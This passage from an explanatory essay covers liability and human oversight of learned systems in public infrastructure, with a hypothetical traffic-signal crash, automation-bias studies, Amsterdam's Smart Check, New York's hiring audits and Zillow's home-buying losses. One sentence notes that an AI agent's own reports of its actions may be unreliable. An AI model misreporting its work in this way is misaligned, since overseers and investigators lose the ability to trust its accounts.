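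Few claimants could find a defect by examining a neural network, and the directive makes defects easier to prove in several ways. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include test results and logs. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

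Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and lost data. The brewery that lost a batch to the cloudy water would have to rely on other law. The directive makes manufacturers and other suppliers of the product liable, but not a city that merely uses the software, so a claim against the city normally requires proof of fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

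A model can't be careless, so a claimant has to look for fault in what people did with it. They may have failed to test it in heavy rain, ignored signs of model drift or set its safety limits too loosely. The claimant's expert could run a stored copy of the model on the data from the day of the accident, then change one thing at a time. If a stricter limit prevents the harm in the rerun, that is good evidence that the loose limit contributed to the accident. Software is easier to investigate than people in this respect, because a human operator's decisions can't be rerun.

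The method works only if the deployer has kept the exact version of the model and the data it received. Logs kept for only six months are little use to someone who sues after a year. AI agents are even harder to investigate because the same agent may act differently on a second run and its own reports may be unreliable.

### Is anyone really to blame?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody is answerable for what a machine does. He reasoned that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can foresee and control it. They can do this when the machine follows fixed rules, but a machine that learns while it operates can change its behaviour in ways that neither its maker nor its user can predict, so it would be unjust to hold them responsible. The machine can't take the blame itself. Matthias concluded that we must either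 give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

The argument's step about foresight is weak. The engineers on the German heating network could not have predicted everything their learned controller did, but they knew it might do something unwanted and had the old rules take over if the temperature left its range. We likewise expect a dog owner to use a lead even though she doesn't know whom her dog will bite.

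Deborah Johnson makes a related reply in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), arguing that whether there is a gap depends on the arrangements people make about responsibility, not on the technology alone. If a city refuses to switch on a learned system until someone has agreed to answer for it, there will be someone to ask when it fails. Her argument seems right about accountability and compensation but is less convincing about blame. Strict liability can make a supplier pay for an accident that no reasonable test would have prevented, and the victim may still find that nobody did anything wrong.

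When an automated system fails, somebody often gets blamed, and Madeleine Clare Elish points out that it may be the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human closest to the system can take the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Much of the discussion afterwards was about the pilots' mistakes.

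Johnson's remedy can make Elish's problem worse if organisations assign the duties badly. An employer could satisfy California's law on paper by naming a junior employee to corroborate 200 disciplinary decisions a day. Her name would be on every decision, so there would be no gap, but she would have had little chance to get them right.

### One crash, three parties

Suppose a European city installs a learned traffic-signal system in 2028. At one junction, 30 metres across, the system can choose the all-red interval, the few seconds when every direction has a red light so that the junction can empty. A five-metre car that enters at 40 kilometres an hour, just before its light turns red, has to travel 35 metres to clear the junction, which takes about 3.2 seconds. The system has learned that shorter intervals reduce delay, and one evening it chooses 2 seconds, the shortest its limits allow.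 The car has gone only 22 metres when the cross traffic gets a green light. A van hits the car and seriously injures its driver.

An operator in the control room was watching 300 junctions. A warning about the short interval, one of dozens on her screen, had been there for 40 seconds.

Pittsburgh's Surtrac could not have caused the crash this way, because it leaves the changeover to the ordinary signal controller. An investigator would therefore ask why the new system could alter the interval at all, and who set the minimum at 2 seconds. The table shows how the answers change each party's position.

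| What the investigation finds | Supplier | City | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier set a 2-second minimum for junctions of every size, and the city followed the instructions | Probably liable for a defective product | Probably not at fault, unless it ignored earlier near misses | Not at fault |
| The instructions required 3.5 seconds at this junction, and the city's engineers entered 2 | Possibly liable, if the software should have rejected the value | Probably at fault, and in breach of its duty to follow instructions | Not at fault |
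| The supplier had fixed the interval, and the city altered the software to unlock it | Probably not liable | May take on the duties of both provider and manufacturer | Not at fault |
| The operator had one clear warning, five minutes and the authority to act, and did nothing | Still liable for any defect | Normally pays for its employee's negligence | At fault, and may face discipline |

The injured driver doesn't need to know who was at fault before she sues. She can start with the supplier, point out that the lights sent two streams of traffic into each other, and ask the court to order disclosure of the logs. If a defect and the city's mistake both contributed, the supplier can't pay her less because of the city's share, but it can then try to recover some of the money from the city. In the United States, her case would depend on state law. Cities there often have immunity for planning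 decisions, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

The AI Act would also matter if the system counts as a high-risk safety component, which it probably does because its failure endangered people on a public road. The crash would then be a "serious incident", which the provider has to report to the authorities. The city would have to show that its overseer could do her job, which would be difficult because she had 300 junctions to oversee and a 40-second warning.

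On those facts the operator did very little wrong, but she is the easiest person to blame, because her screen showed the warning and the logs record that she did not respond. The city and the supplier might find it convenient to call the crash human error. They could also settle with the driver and never explain publicly who chose 2 seconds. To prevent this, the city could have specified in the contract, before the system went live, who sets the minimum interval, who checks it against the width of each junction, and who has to explain it to the council if someone gets hurt.

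## Can human supervisors catch its mistakes?

The operator in the crash example had 40 seconds to notice one warning among dozens. A better-run city would give her fewer junctions and a clearer screen, but research on supervision suggests her job would still be hard, partly because the systems she watches usually work.

### What the law asks of a supervisor

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The European Commission's annotated copy, *Article 14*, lists what the overseer must be able to do: understand the system's abilities and limits, spot anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system in a safe state. The provider must also enable her to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, or lack of output, over other evidence. For software that identifies people remotely, such as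 by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there can be exceptions for uses such as policing. Article 14 doesn't require two-person confirmation for water or traffic systems.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for reducing automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. A provider can warn about the bias in a manual, but the city deploying the system decides how many junctions the operator has to watch.

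Article 14 says that oversight should suit a system's risks, autonomy and context, but it doesn't prescribe how much to delegate. Sharma and Pursiainen are more specific about when to use each of their four modes of oversight.

| Mode | Conditions for choosing it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | The task is routine or people are too slow, and the design itself ensures safety | Balancing load on a power grid within milliseconds |
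| On the loop: the system acts unless stopped | The process is stable, but a person must be able to take over if the system misreads a problem | Predictive maintenance, steady running |
| In the loop: the system acts after approval | An error could cause major physical, social or environmental harm | Restoring service after an outage |
| In command: people set goals and limits | The situation is unexpected and needs political, legal or ethical judgement | A large-scale infrastructure failure |

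A utility can combine these modes. A waterworks might let software dose chemicals in ordinary weather, require approval before it reroutes water around a burst main, and leave flood strategy to managers. Sharma and Pursiainen want people in command during a crisis because humans can interpret unfamiliar situations, but they acknowledge that stress and too much information impair human judgement. On-the-loop supervisors have the opposite problem, because a stable process gives them very little to do.

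### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why this is a problem, drawing mainly on industrial plants. She starts by noting that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which usually means watching the system and taking over when something unusual happens.

The operator therefore still has to handle the hardest cases, but without the practice that used to prepare her for them. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing above and below the target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner and struggle to tell whether a swing comes from the original fault or from her own correction.

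The supervisor's knowledge of the plant also fades, because people remember best what they use often. New staff may never acquire it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on supervisors who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations would not have those skills.

A supervisor who takes over suddenly also knows too little about what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have time to do this.

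Having the supervisor only watch and call an expert when necessary is unreliable, because even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm is therefore needed, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Requiring the supervisor to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down figures without taking them in.

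The automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a dosing pump is slowly clogging. The controller keeps raising the pump's setting, so the water stays clear and nothing looks wrong until the pump reaches its maximum.

Even a fully attentive supervisor can't check the computer's reasoning as it works, because the company installed it to decide faster than she does and take more into account. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company automated the decision because human judgement wasn't good enough, her judgement of the results is doubtful too. Bainbridge called the supervisor's task impossible, and added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice at intervening.

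This argument gives reasons why supervisors fail but no estimate of how often they do. It also applies less to some processes than to others. Bainbridge recommended an automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and an automatic response where a failure develops within seconds. Manual shutdown can work if the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator finds out what is wrong. The traffic operator didn't have that time, but a dosing supervisor often will, because water moves slowly through a treatment plant.

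### How many alarms are real?

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, and one in 1,000 is faulty. An operator who had to approve them all in an eight-hour shift would have less than three seconds for each. The company adds a monitor, a second program that flags suspicious decisions for her to check. It catches 95% of the faulty decisions and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones.

Faulty decisions = 10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10

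Real alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

False alarms = 9,990 × 0.02 = about 200

The operator gets about 209 alarms, of which 9 or 10 are real. This gives her 2.3 minutes per alarm if she takes no breaks and does nothing else. If a proper check takes five minutes, she can get through 96 alarms in the shift, including only about four of the real ones. On average, one faulty decision every two days raises no alarm.

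Three operators covering 24 hours would have nearly seven minutes per alarm on average. But alarms often come in bursts, for example when a storm muddies the river, so the operators would have less time for each one when it matters most.

The table shows what happens if the company improves one part of the arrangement and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Alarms a day | Share that are real | Time per alarm, one operator |
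|---|---|---|---|
| None | 209 | 1 in 22 | 2.3 minutes |
| The monitor catches 99% of faults | 210 | 1 in 21 | 2.3 minutes |
| The monitor flags only 0.2% of sound decisions | 29 | 1 in 3 | 16 minutes |
| The system makes a tenth as many faulty decisions | 201 | 1 in 212 | 2.4 minutes |

Cutting false alarms helps the operator most, though a monitor that raises fewer alarms will usually miss more faults. In the last row, the service is much safer, but the operator has almost as many alarms to check and more than 99% of them are false. This is a version of Bainbridge's irony. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier research on automation, notes that false alarms often lead people to underuse an automated aid.

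The calculation also assumes that the operator recognises a faulty decision once she looks at it. Experiments suggest that often she won't.

### What people do with bad advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. Some models used gender and nationality, and others ignored them.

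In Italy and Germany, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals chose which applicant to hire or lend to in each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. About a third worked without AI, a third saw a fair model's recommendations, and a third saw a discriminatory model's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

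The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. Those working alone favoured women. The discriminatory model, which was biased towards men and Germans, shifted choices against women and Italians. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

The professionals often overrode the models, partly to suit their own preferences. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, though most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, but the bad advice still influenced participants. The stakes were only a few euros, so people might take more care with a real job or loan. Still, a clear warning made no difference to how often these professionals followed the model, which is discouraging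 for a law that relies on awareness.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists deferred much more. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. No hospital would keep a system that was wrong this often, so we can't tell from these figures how many errors would get through in practice, but rarer errors would give radiologists even less reason to be suspicious.

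People can also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. These experiments suggest that people find it hard to tell when a system is right, so telling supervisors to trust it less would prevent some errors and cause others.

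The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists' use of AI, reports that the effect of time pressure is less clear. Giving supervisors more time for each alarm may therefore not be enough to ensure that they correct mistakes.

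Some of this research probably exaggerates the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. The four that found no bias all tested experts on work that resembled their jobs. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found that doctors who had a chatbot's help wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence that the doctors with help weren't simply copying the chatbot, but not that they would have caught its errors.

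None of these experiments involved a pump or a traffic light. Their error rates were also much higher than one in 1,000, so they provide little evidence about the long quiet periods that worried Bainbridge.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules requiring human supervision can do harm. Of the 41 laws, bills and official documents he examined, 20 restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasised human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement.

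Green thinks none of these approaches reliably protects people. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions with token reviews like Uber's. Giving people discretion to override software can make decisions worse. American judges often overrode software recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. For human involvement to be meaningful, reviewers are supposed to understand the software and not depend on it. But explanations sometimes increased people's trust in wrong advice, and training reduced automation bias without eliminating it.

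Green argues that requiring supervision that doesn't work makes a bad system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as it didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the program. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use a program meant to improve sentencing if it can't change any sentences.

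Oversight rules also make it easier to blame junior staff, a problem Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy detective work, even though he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would make institutions justify a system before they use it. An agency would have to explain in writing why using the software is acceptable at all, how much individual judgement the decision needs, and whether tests show that the software is accurate and fair enough for the stakes. If the decision needs little judgement and the software has proved reliable, software could do most of the deciding. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the software is unreliable, people would decide alone. In between, people would decide by default, and software could help only if research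 showed that it improved their decisions.

Under Green's proposal, an agency that planned to rely on human supervisors would have to show that they could do the job, through experiments first on ordinary volunteers and then on practitioners. It would also have to keep monitoring the supervisors after the system launched. The public or an elected body would review the agency's report and could reject it. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments there need the council's approval, after a public meeting, to use surveillance technology.

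Green was writing mostly about courts, police and welfare offices, but his test also works for a water utility. Choosing a coagulant dose needs little individual judgement, so software with a good record could probably do most of it. Deciding which district loses water pressure in a drought is much more political.

He says that if officials don't trust a system without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. This seems right for systems that are often wrong. It is less persuasive for a system that is right 999 times in 1,000, where a city might reasonably want someone to look for the remaining error, but the city would then need evidence that a person can find it.

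### When human review helped

Green cites one study in which staff corrected many of an algorithm's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) examined child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A program gives them a risk score for each case. Some scores were miscalculated, so the researchers could compare the scores workers saw with the ones they should have seen.

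The workers were more likely to override a score when it was badly wrong. They were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high, so they were more likely to catch a missed danger than to spare a family a needless investigation. They investigated about 30% of the cases with the lowest scores, and declined to investigate about a third of those the program had marked for mandatory investigation, even though they needed approval to decline. At Amazon, by contrast, having to justify overrides made staff reluctant to make them.

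*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) credits the workers' autonomy and their access to the correct records. They also had information from the call itself. The records and the call gave them evidence that didn't come from the program, but the radiologists had independent evidence too, in the mammogram. So such evidence isn't enough if the advice changes how people interpret it. According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on wrong advice if they make their own decision before seeing it. Explanations help when they make the answer easier to check than to work out from scratch.

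A waterworks could apply these findings by having an operator run a jar test and write down her own dose before she sees the model's. She wouldn't have time to do this for all 209 alarms a day, but she could do it for a few decisions chosen at random. The traffic operator can't do anything similar in 40 seconds, so a fixed minimum for the all-red interval would protect drivers better than she could.

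The law could require evidence that supervision works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist could confirm that the traffic operator has a stop button, while an experiment could put known faults into a simulated shift and count how many she stops. The simulated shift should include long stretches without faults, as her real shifts do. The test should use a simulator because, as Bainbridge warned, operators stop trusting a live system that is deliberately made to fail more often. If the operator stops only three of ten faults, the city should tighten the system's limits or give her fewer junctions, then test her again.

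## What can workers, residents and auditors do from outside?

A city can test its traffic operators with simulated faults, but a pedestrian who thinks she waits too long at her junction can't order such a test. She doesn't know whether a machine-learning system times the lights, who set its limits or how many other people have complained. Several measures are meant to help people in her position. Most of the evidence on how they work comes from welfare and hiring, where software helps make decisions about individuals who can object.

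### Public registers

Anyone can read a public register of the algorithms an authority uses. The Dutch government runs one called the Algorithm Register. Its entry *Researchworthiness* covers Smart Check, a model Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation. The entry lists the data the model used, the city's impact assessments and the staff who handled a flagged application. One employee checked whether the flag was justified, another investigated, and a third made the final decision.

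A resident would learn much less about how well the model worked. The entry gives September 2023 as the end date but no reason. The city cancelled the project over possible bias, yet the page still describes the model as fairer and more accurate than staff, even though the city last changed it in September 2025, nearly two years after the cancellation. The city submitted Smart Check to the register only in spring 2023, after years of development, and nothing suggests the entry influenced the later decision to stop.

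Registers can also leave systems out. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City still has no complete inventory of its AI tools, according to the state comptroller's audit. The city relies on its agencies to report their own tools. Its annual list reached a record length in March, but the length doesn't show how many tools are missing. The city was also required to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June to assess the tools and handle complaints. By September, the city had budgeted for six posts and announced little else.

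### Impact assessments

In an impact assessment, an organisation describes whom a system it plans to use could harm and how. Outsiders can use the assessment only if the organisation publishes it or consults them. Amsterdam did more than most cities. It assessed Smart Check's effects on privacy and human rights, and its data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

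Comments from the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates, led the city to use fewer variables and to leave out age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead because the council could only advise.

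### Why Amsterdam stopped Smart Check

Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people's homes. The city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them justified, and hoped to save €2.4 million a year. It chose a type of model whose predictions staff could trace, and it left out gender and nationality. But it trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so the model could still learn old biases through other characteristics.

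The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists who obtained the code and results, shows that a different measure can reverse the apparent bias. The first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, so it looked biased against non-Dutch applicants. But among the people it flagged, the flag was wrong for 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch, which looks like bias against the Dutch. If the true rate of faulty applications differs between groups, narrowing one gap tends to widen the other.

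The developers then gave less weight in training to past cases in which someone with a non-Western nationality had made a serious error, and more weight to similar cases involving Western nationals. On the test data, this almost closed the gap between the two groups, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, and it was biased again, this time in the opposite direction. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. It also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

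The excess of investigations is fairly easy to explain, since more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags. The reversed bias is harder to account for, though with so few applications some of it could be chance. In its summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the city calls the bias analysis inconclusive and claims that the model seemed to produce fewer false positives than the old method. That conflicts with the account from Lighthouse Reports, which says the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two directly.

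Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The project team had wanted to test it for about another year. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Amsterdam's own trial on real applications therefore did more to change the decision than the earlier assessments had, helped by an official who expected to face criticism. The journalists published their audit in 2025, too late to affect the decision, although Rotterdam also suspended a welfare model after outsiders examined it. The Amsterdam audit let other people check the city's reasons, but it depended on the city, which ran the calculations on its private data and could not reproduce all of its earlier results.

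Stopping the model did not make the process fair. Caseworkers went back to screening applications, although the city's own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Amsterdam promised a report on this bias but, as of mid-2025, had postponed it several times.

### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023 New York City has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it, and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 100 of 400 men (25%) and 60 of 300 women (20%), the women's impact ratio is 20/25, or 0.8. By a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, notes that the audits measure only this kind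 of bias, and only by race and gender. They also don't show whether the tool picks good workers.

Few employers seem to have published audits or notices in the early period. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a study in which students spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking for an audit. They found 14 audits and 12 notices to candidates among 267 employers with open jobs in the city.

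The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that replace a person's judgement or substantially assist it, for instance because the employer gives the score more weight than any other criterion. An outsider can't see how much weight a recruiter gives a score. The employer decides first whether the law covers its tool, and an employer with a bad impact ratio has a reason to decide that it doesn't.

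The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help. The comparison reflects the quality of the department's checks, but it doesn't measure how many employers ignore the law, because all 32 companies had at least published something.

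*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools altogether because of the law, even though the city wasn't enforcing it. It is hard to know whether applicants benefited. The law doesn't require an audit of recruiters who screen applications without such a tool, so any bias they have is less likely to be discovered.

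### Complaints and explanations

Filing a complaint takes no technical knowledge and could alert a regulator to employers that publish nothing. But when the New York State comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, New York City's general helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer in question.

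The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. This is not very reassuring, since the department relied mainly on complaints to find violations. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including clearer instructions and better tracking. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for a complaint.

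Enforcement may be getting stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to companies from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has gained money, staff and a data-analysis division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its concerns. Fines for breaking the hiring law can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

People also can't complain about software they don't know about. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell employees when they use AI for certain employment decisions, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) lists protections in six American states and cities, many of which let workers go to a court or an agency. A court can make a company reveal more than a public register does. The drivers who sued Uber in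 Amsterdam, for example, won an order for the company to explain its decisions about them.

### Less openness for infrastructure

The EU's AI Act gives outsiders less information about infrastructure systems than about most other high-risk systems. Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it, but it exempts critical infrastructure systems (Future of Life Institute, *Article 27*).

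The Act, as adopted in 2024, makes two further exceptions for infrastructure systems. Article 49 requires most high-risk systems to be registered in an EU database, much of which is public, but infrastructure systems are registered only at national level. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them, unless it is an infrastructure system. Like the other high-risk duties, the Article 27 assessment isn't compulsory until December 2027, even for a welfare office.

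The exceptions probably exist for security reasons, since a public list of the software that protects each waterworks could help an attacker choose a target. That is a good reason to keep technical details secret, but a weaker reason to skip assessing how a system affects people's rights, because a utility could show the assessment to a regulator in confidence. Security also doesn't fully justify denying residents a right to an explanation. A utility could usually tell them why their district lost power before others without revealing how to break into its network.

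The right to an explanation would be of limited use for traffic lights, because a signal plan isn't normally a decision about one person. The harm shows up in totals, such as the total time pedestrians spend waiting to cross outside a clinic, so residents need published measurements and someone who has to act on them.

### A right to stop the system

*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes a three-level scheme to give people outside the control room some of this power. The scheme covers electricity, public buildings and traffic signals.

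| Action | Who can order it | Trigger | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator stop | Engineer on duty | Immediate risk to safety or to the system's integrity | 4 hours |
| Municipal pause | Designated city official | A measure of equity, accessibility or service quality crosses its threshold | 72 hours |
| Civic board hold | Standing board with community representatives | Harm is substantial, persistent or systemic | 30 days |

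During a stop, the service runs on a simpler method the city has already tested. Any resident can request a stop, but only the official or the board can order the two longer kinds, and they must cite a measurement that has crossed its threshold. An engineer can act before all the evidence is available. Each city would set its own thresholds after public discussion.

One of the measures is a disparity ratio. For a power shortage, the city divides the share of a vulnerable group's normal electricity demand that goes unmet by the same share for everyone else. A ratio of 1 means equal burdens. Mushkani suggests 1.2 as a threshold.

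In a simulated shortage, the utility had to cut 76.5 megawatt-hours in a day. Its ordinary controller cut 49.7 from customers with medical or accessibility needs and 26.8 from everyone else, although the vulnerable customers accounted for only about a quarter of demand. Relative to demand, they lost 5.61 times as much electricity as the others. With the override, they lost 14.2 megawatt-hours and the others lost 62.3, which lowered that ratio to 0.69.

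At 0.69, the other customers lose about 45% more electricity, relative to their demand, than vulnerable customers do. The 1.2 limit protects only vulnerable customers, and the override would break it if the city applied it in both directions. Favouring vulnerable customers may well be right, since a power cut could stop someone's medical equipment, but it is a political choice and the city should say so.

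In the traffic simulation, the override gave pedestrians a green light in every cycle and gave buses priority. The median pedestrian wait fell from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds and the average fell by 48.2 seconds, while the average vehicle delay rose by 6.0 seconds. If each vehicle carries one person, total waiting time therefore falls when there are fewer than about eight vehicles per pedestrian.

These results show that the fallback methods can be fairer than the controllers they replace, but the comparison favored them. The data were synthetic, the power controller's cost formula disadvantaged vulnerable customers, and the traffic controller was designed mainly to keep vehicles moving. A city could get some of the same benefit by giving pedestrians more weight in the traffic controller from the start.

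The simulations also had the software switch methods when a measurement crossed its threshold, so they don't show whether a board would meet in time, agree, or resist pressure from a group that wanted an override for its own ends. City staff and community organisations helped design the scheme and rehearsed how to use it, but did not endorse the particular thresholds. No city appears to have tried the scheme, and Mushkani left field trials for later. The main studies in Mushkani's doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI* (2026), are about how Montréal residents judge streets and images of public spaces.

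The pedestrian who waits too long at her junction would have a clearer case under this scheme. In the simulation, a median wait above 60 seconds near a sensitive site triggered the override, so she could ask the city to publish the median wait at her junction and compare it with that limit. Her request would still have to reach the right official, which three-quarters of the test calls in New York failed to do.

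## What has happened when such systems failed?

A city needs some idea of how such systems go wrong before it sets thresholds for stopping one. We know enough about six failures to compare them, though we know more about some than others. Three involved learned systems, one reportedly involved an AI agent, and two involved automation that followed fixed rules. For each, it helps to ask what the system decided, what went wrong, how long it took anyone to notice, who could stop it and who was harmed.

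### Zillow's houses

Zillow, an American property website, started Zillow Offers in 2018 to buy houses directly from their owners, fix them up and resell them. A model predicted each house's resale price, and Zillow used the predictions to decide what to pay. An error of a few per cent could turn a profit into a loss.

In the first quarter of 2021, Zillow's home-buying business helped it make a record profit of $52 million, and the company began buying much faster. By spring, according to Fortune (2022), the market had overheated so much that the model had difficulty predicting prices, and analysts say Zillow believed its own inflated numbers. Demand then weakened. Fortune (2021) reports that sales of homes under $250,000 were level with the previous year in May but down 23% in September. Zillow still bought 9,680 homes from July to September and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public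 (2021), so its unsold stock grew by more than 6,600.

Zillow paused its purchases in October and blamed a shortage of workers to do the repairs. Two weeks later it announced it was closing its home-buying business, and its chief executive said prices were far less predictable than the company had expected. ZDNET's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that forecasting more than six months ahead had proved too hard. About half a year had passed since the model's forecasts began to go wrong. Some delay in noticing such errors is hard to avoid, because a company learns it overpaid for a house only when it tries to sell it, and by then it may have bought thousands more.

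Zillow Group, the parent company, cut the recorded value of its houses by about $304 million for the third quarter because it had paid too much for them. This write-down equals about $31,000 for each house it bought that quarter. Over the whole year the house business lost $881 million before tax, according to Zillow Group's annual results, but that figure also includes the ordinary costs of running the business. The Real Deal's *Zillow reports $880M loss on failed home-flipping business* (2022) puts the average loss at about $25,000 per house sold, before interest. Shareholders bore most of the cost, and a quarter of the staff lost their jobs. People who sold their houses to Zillow at inflated prices gained.

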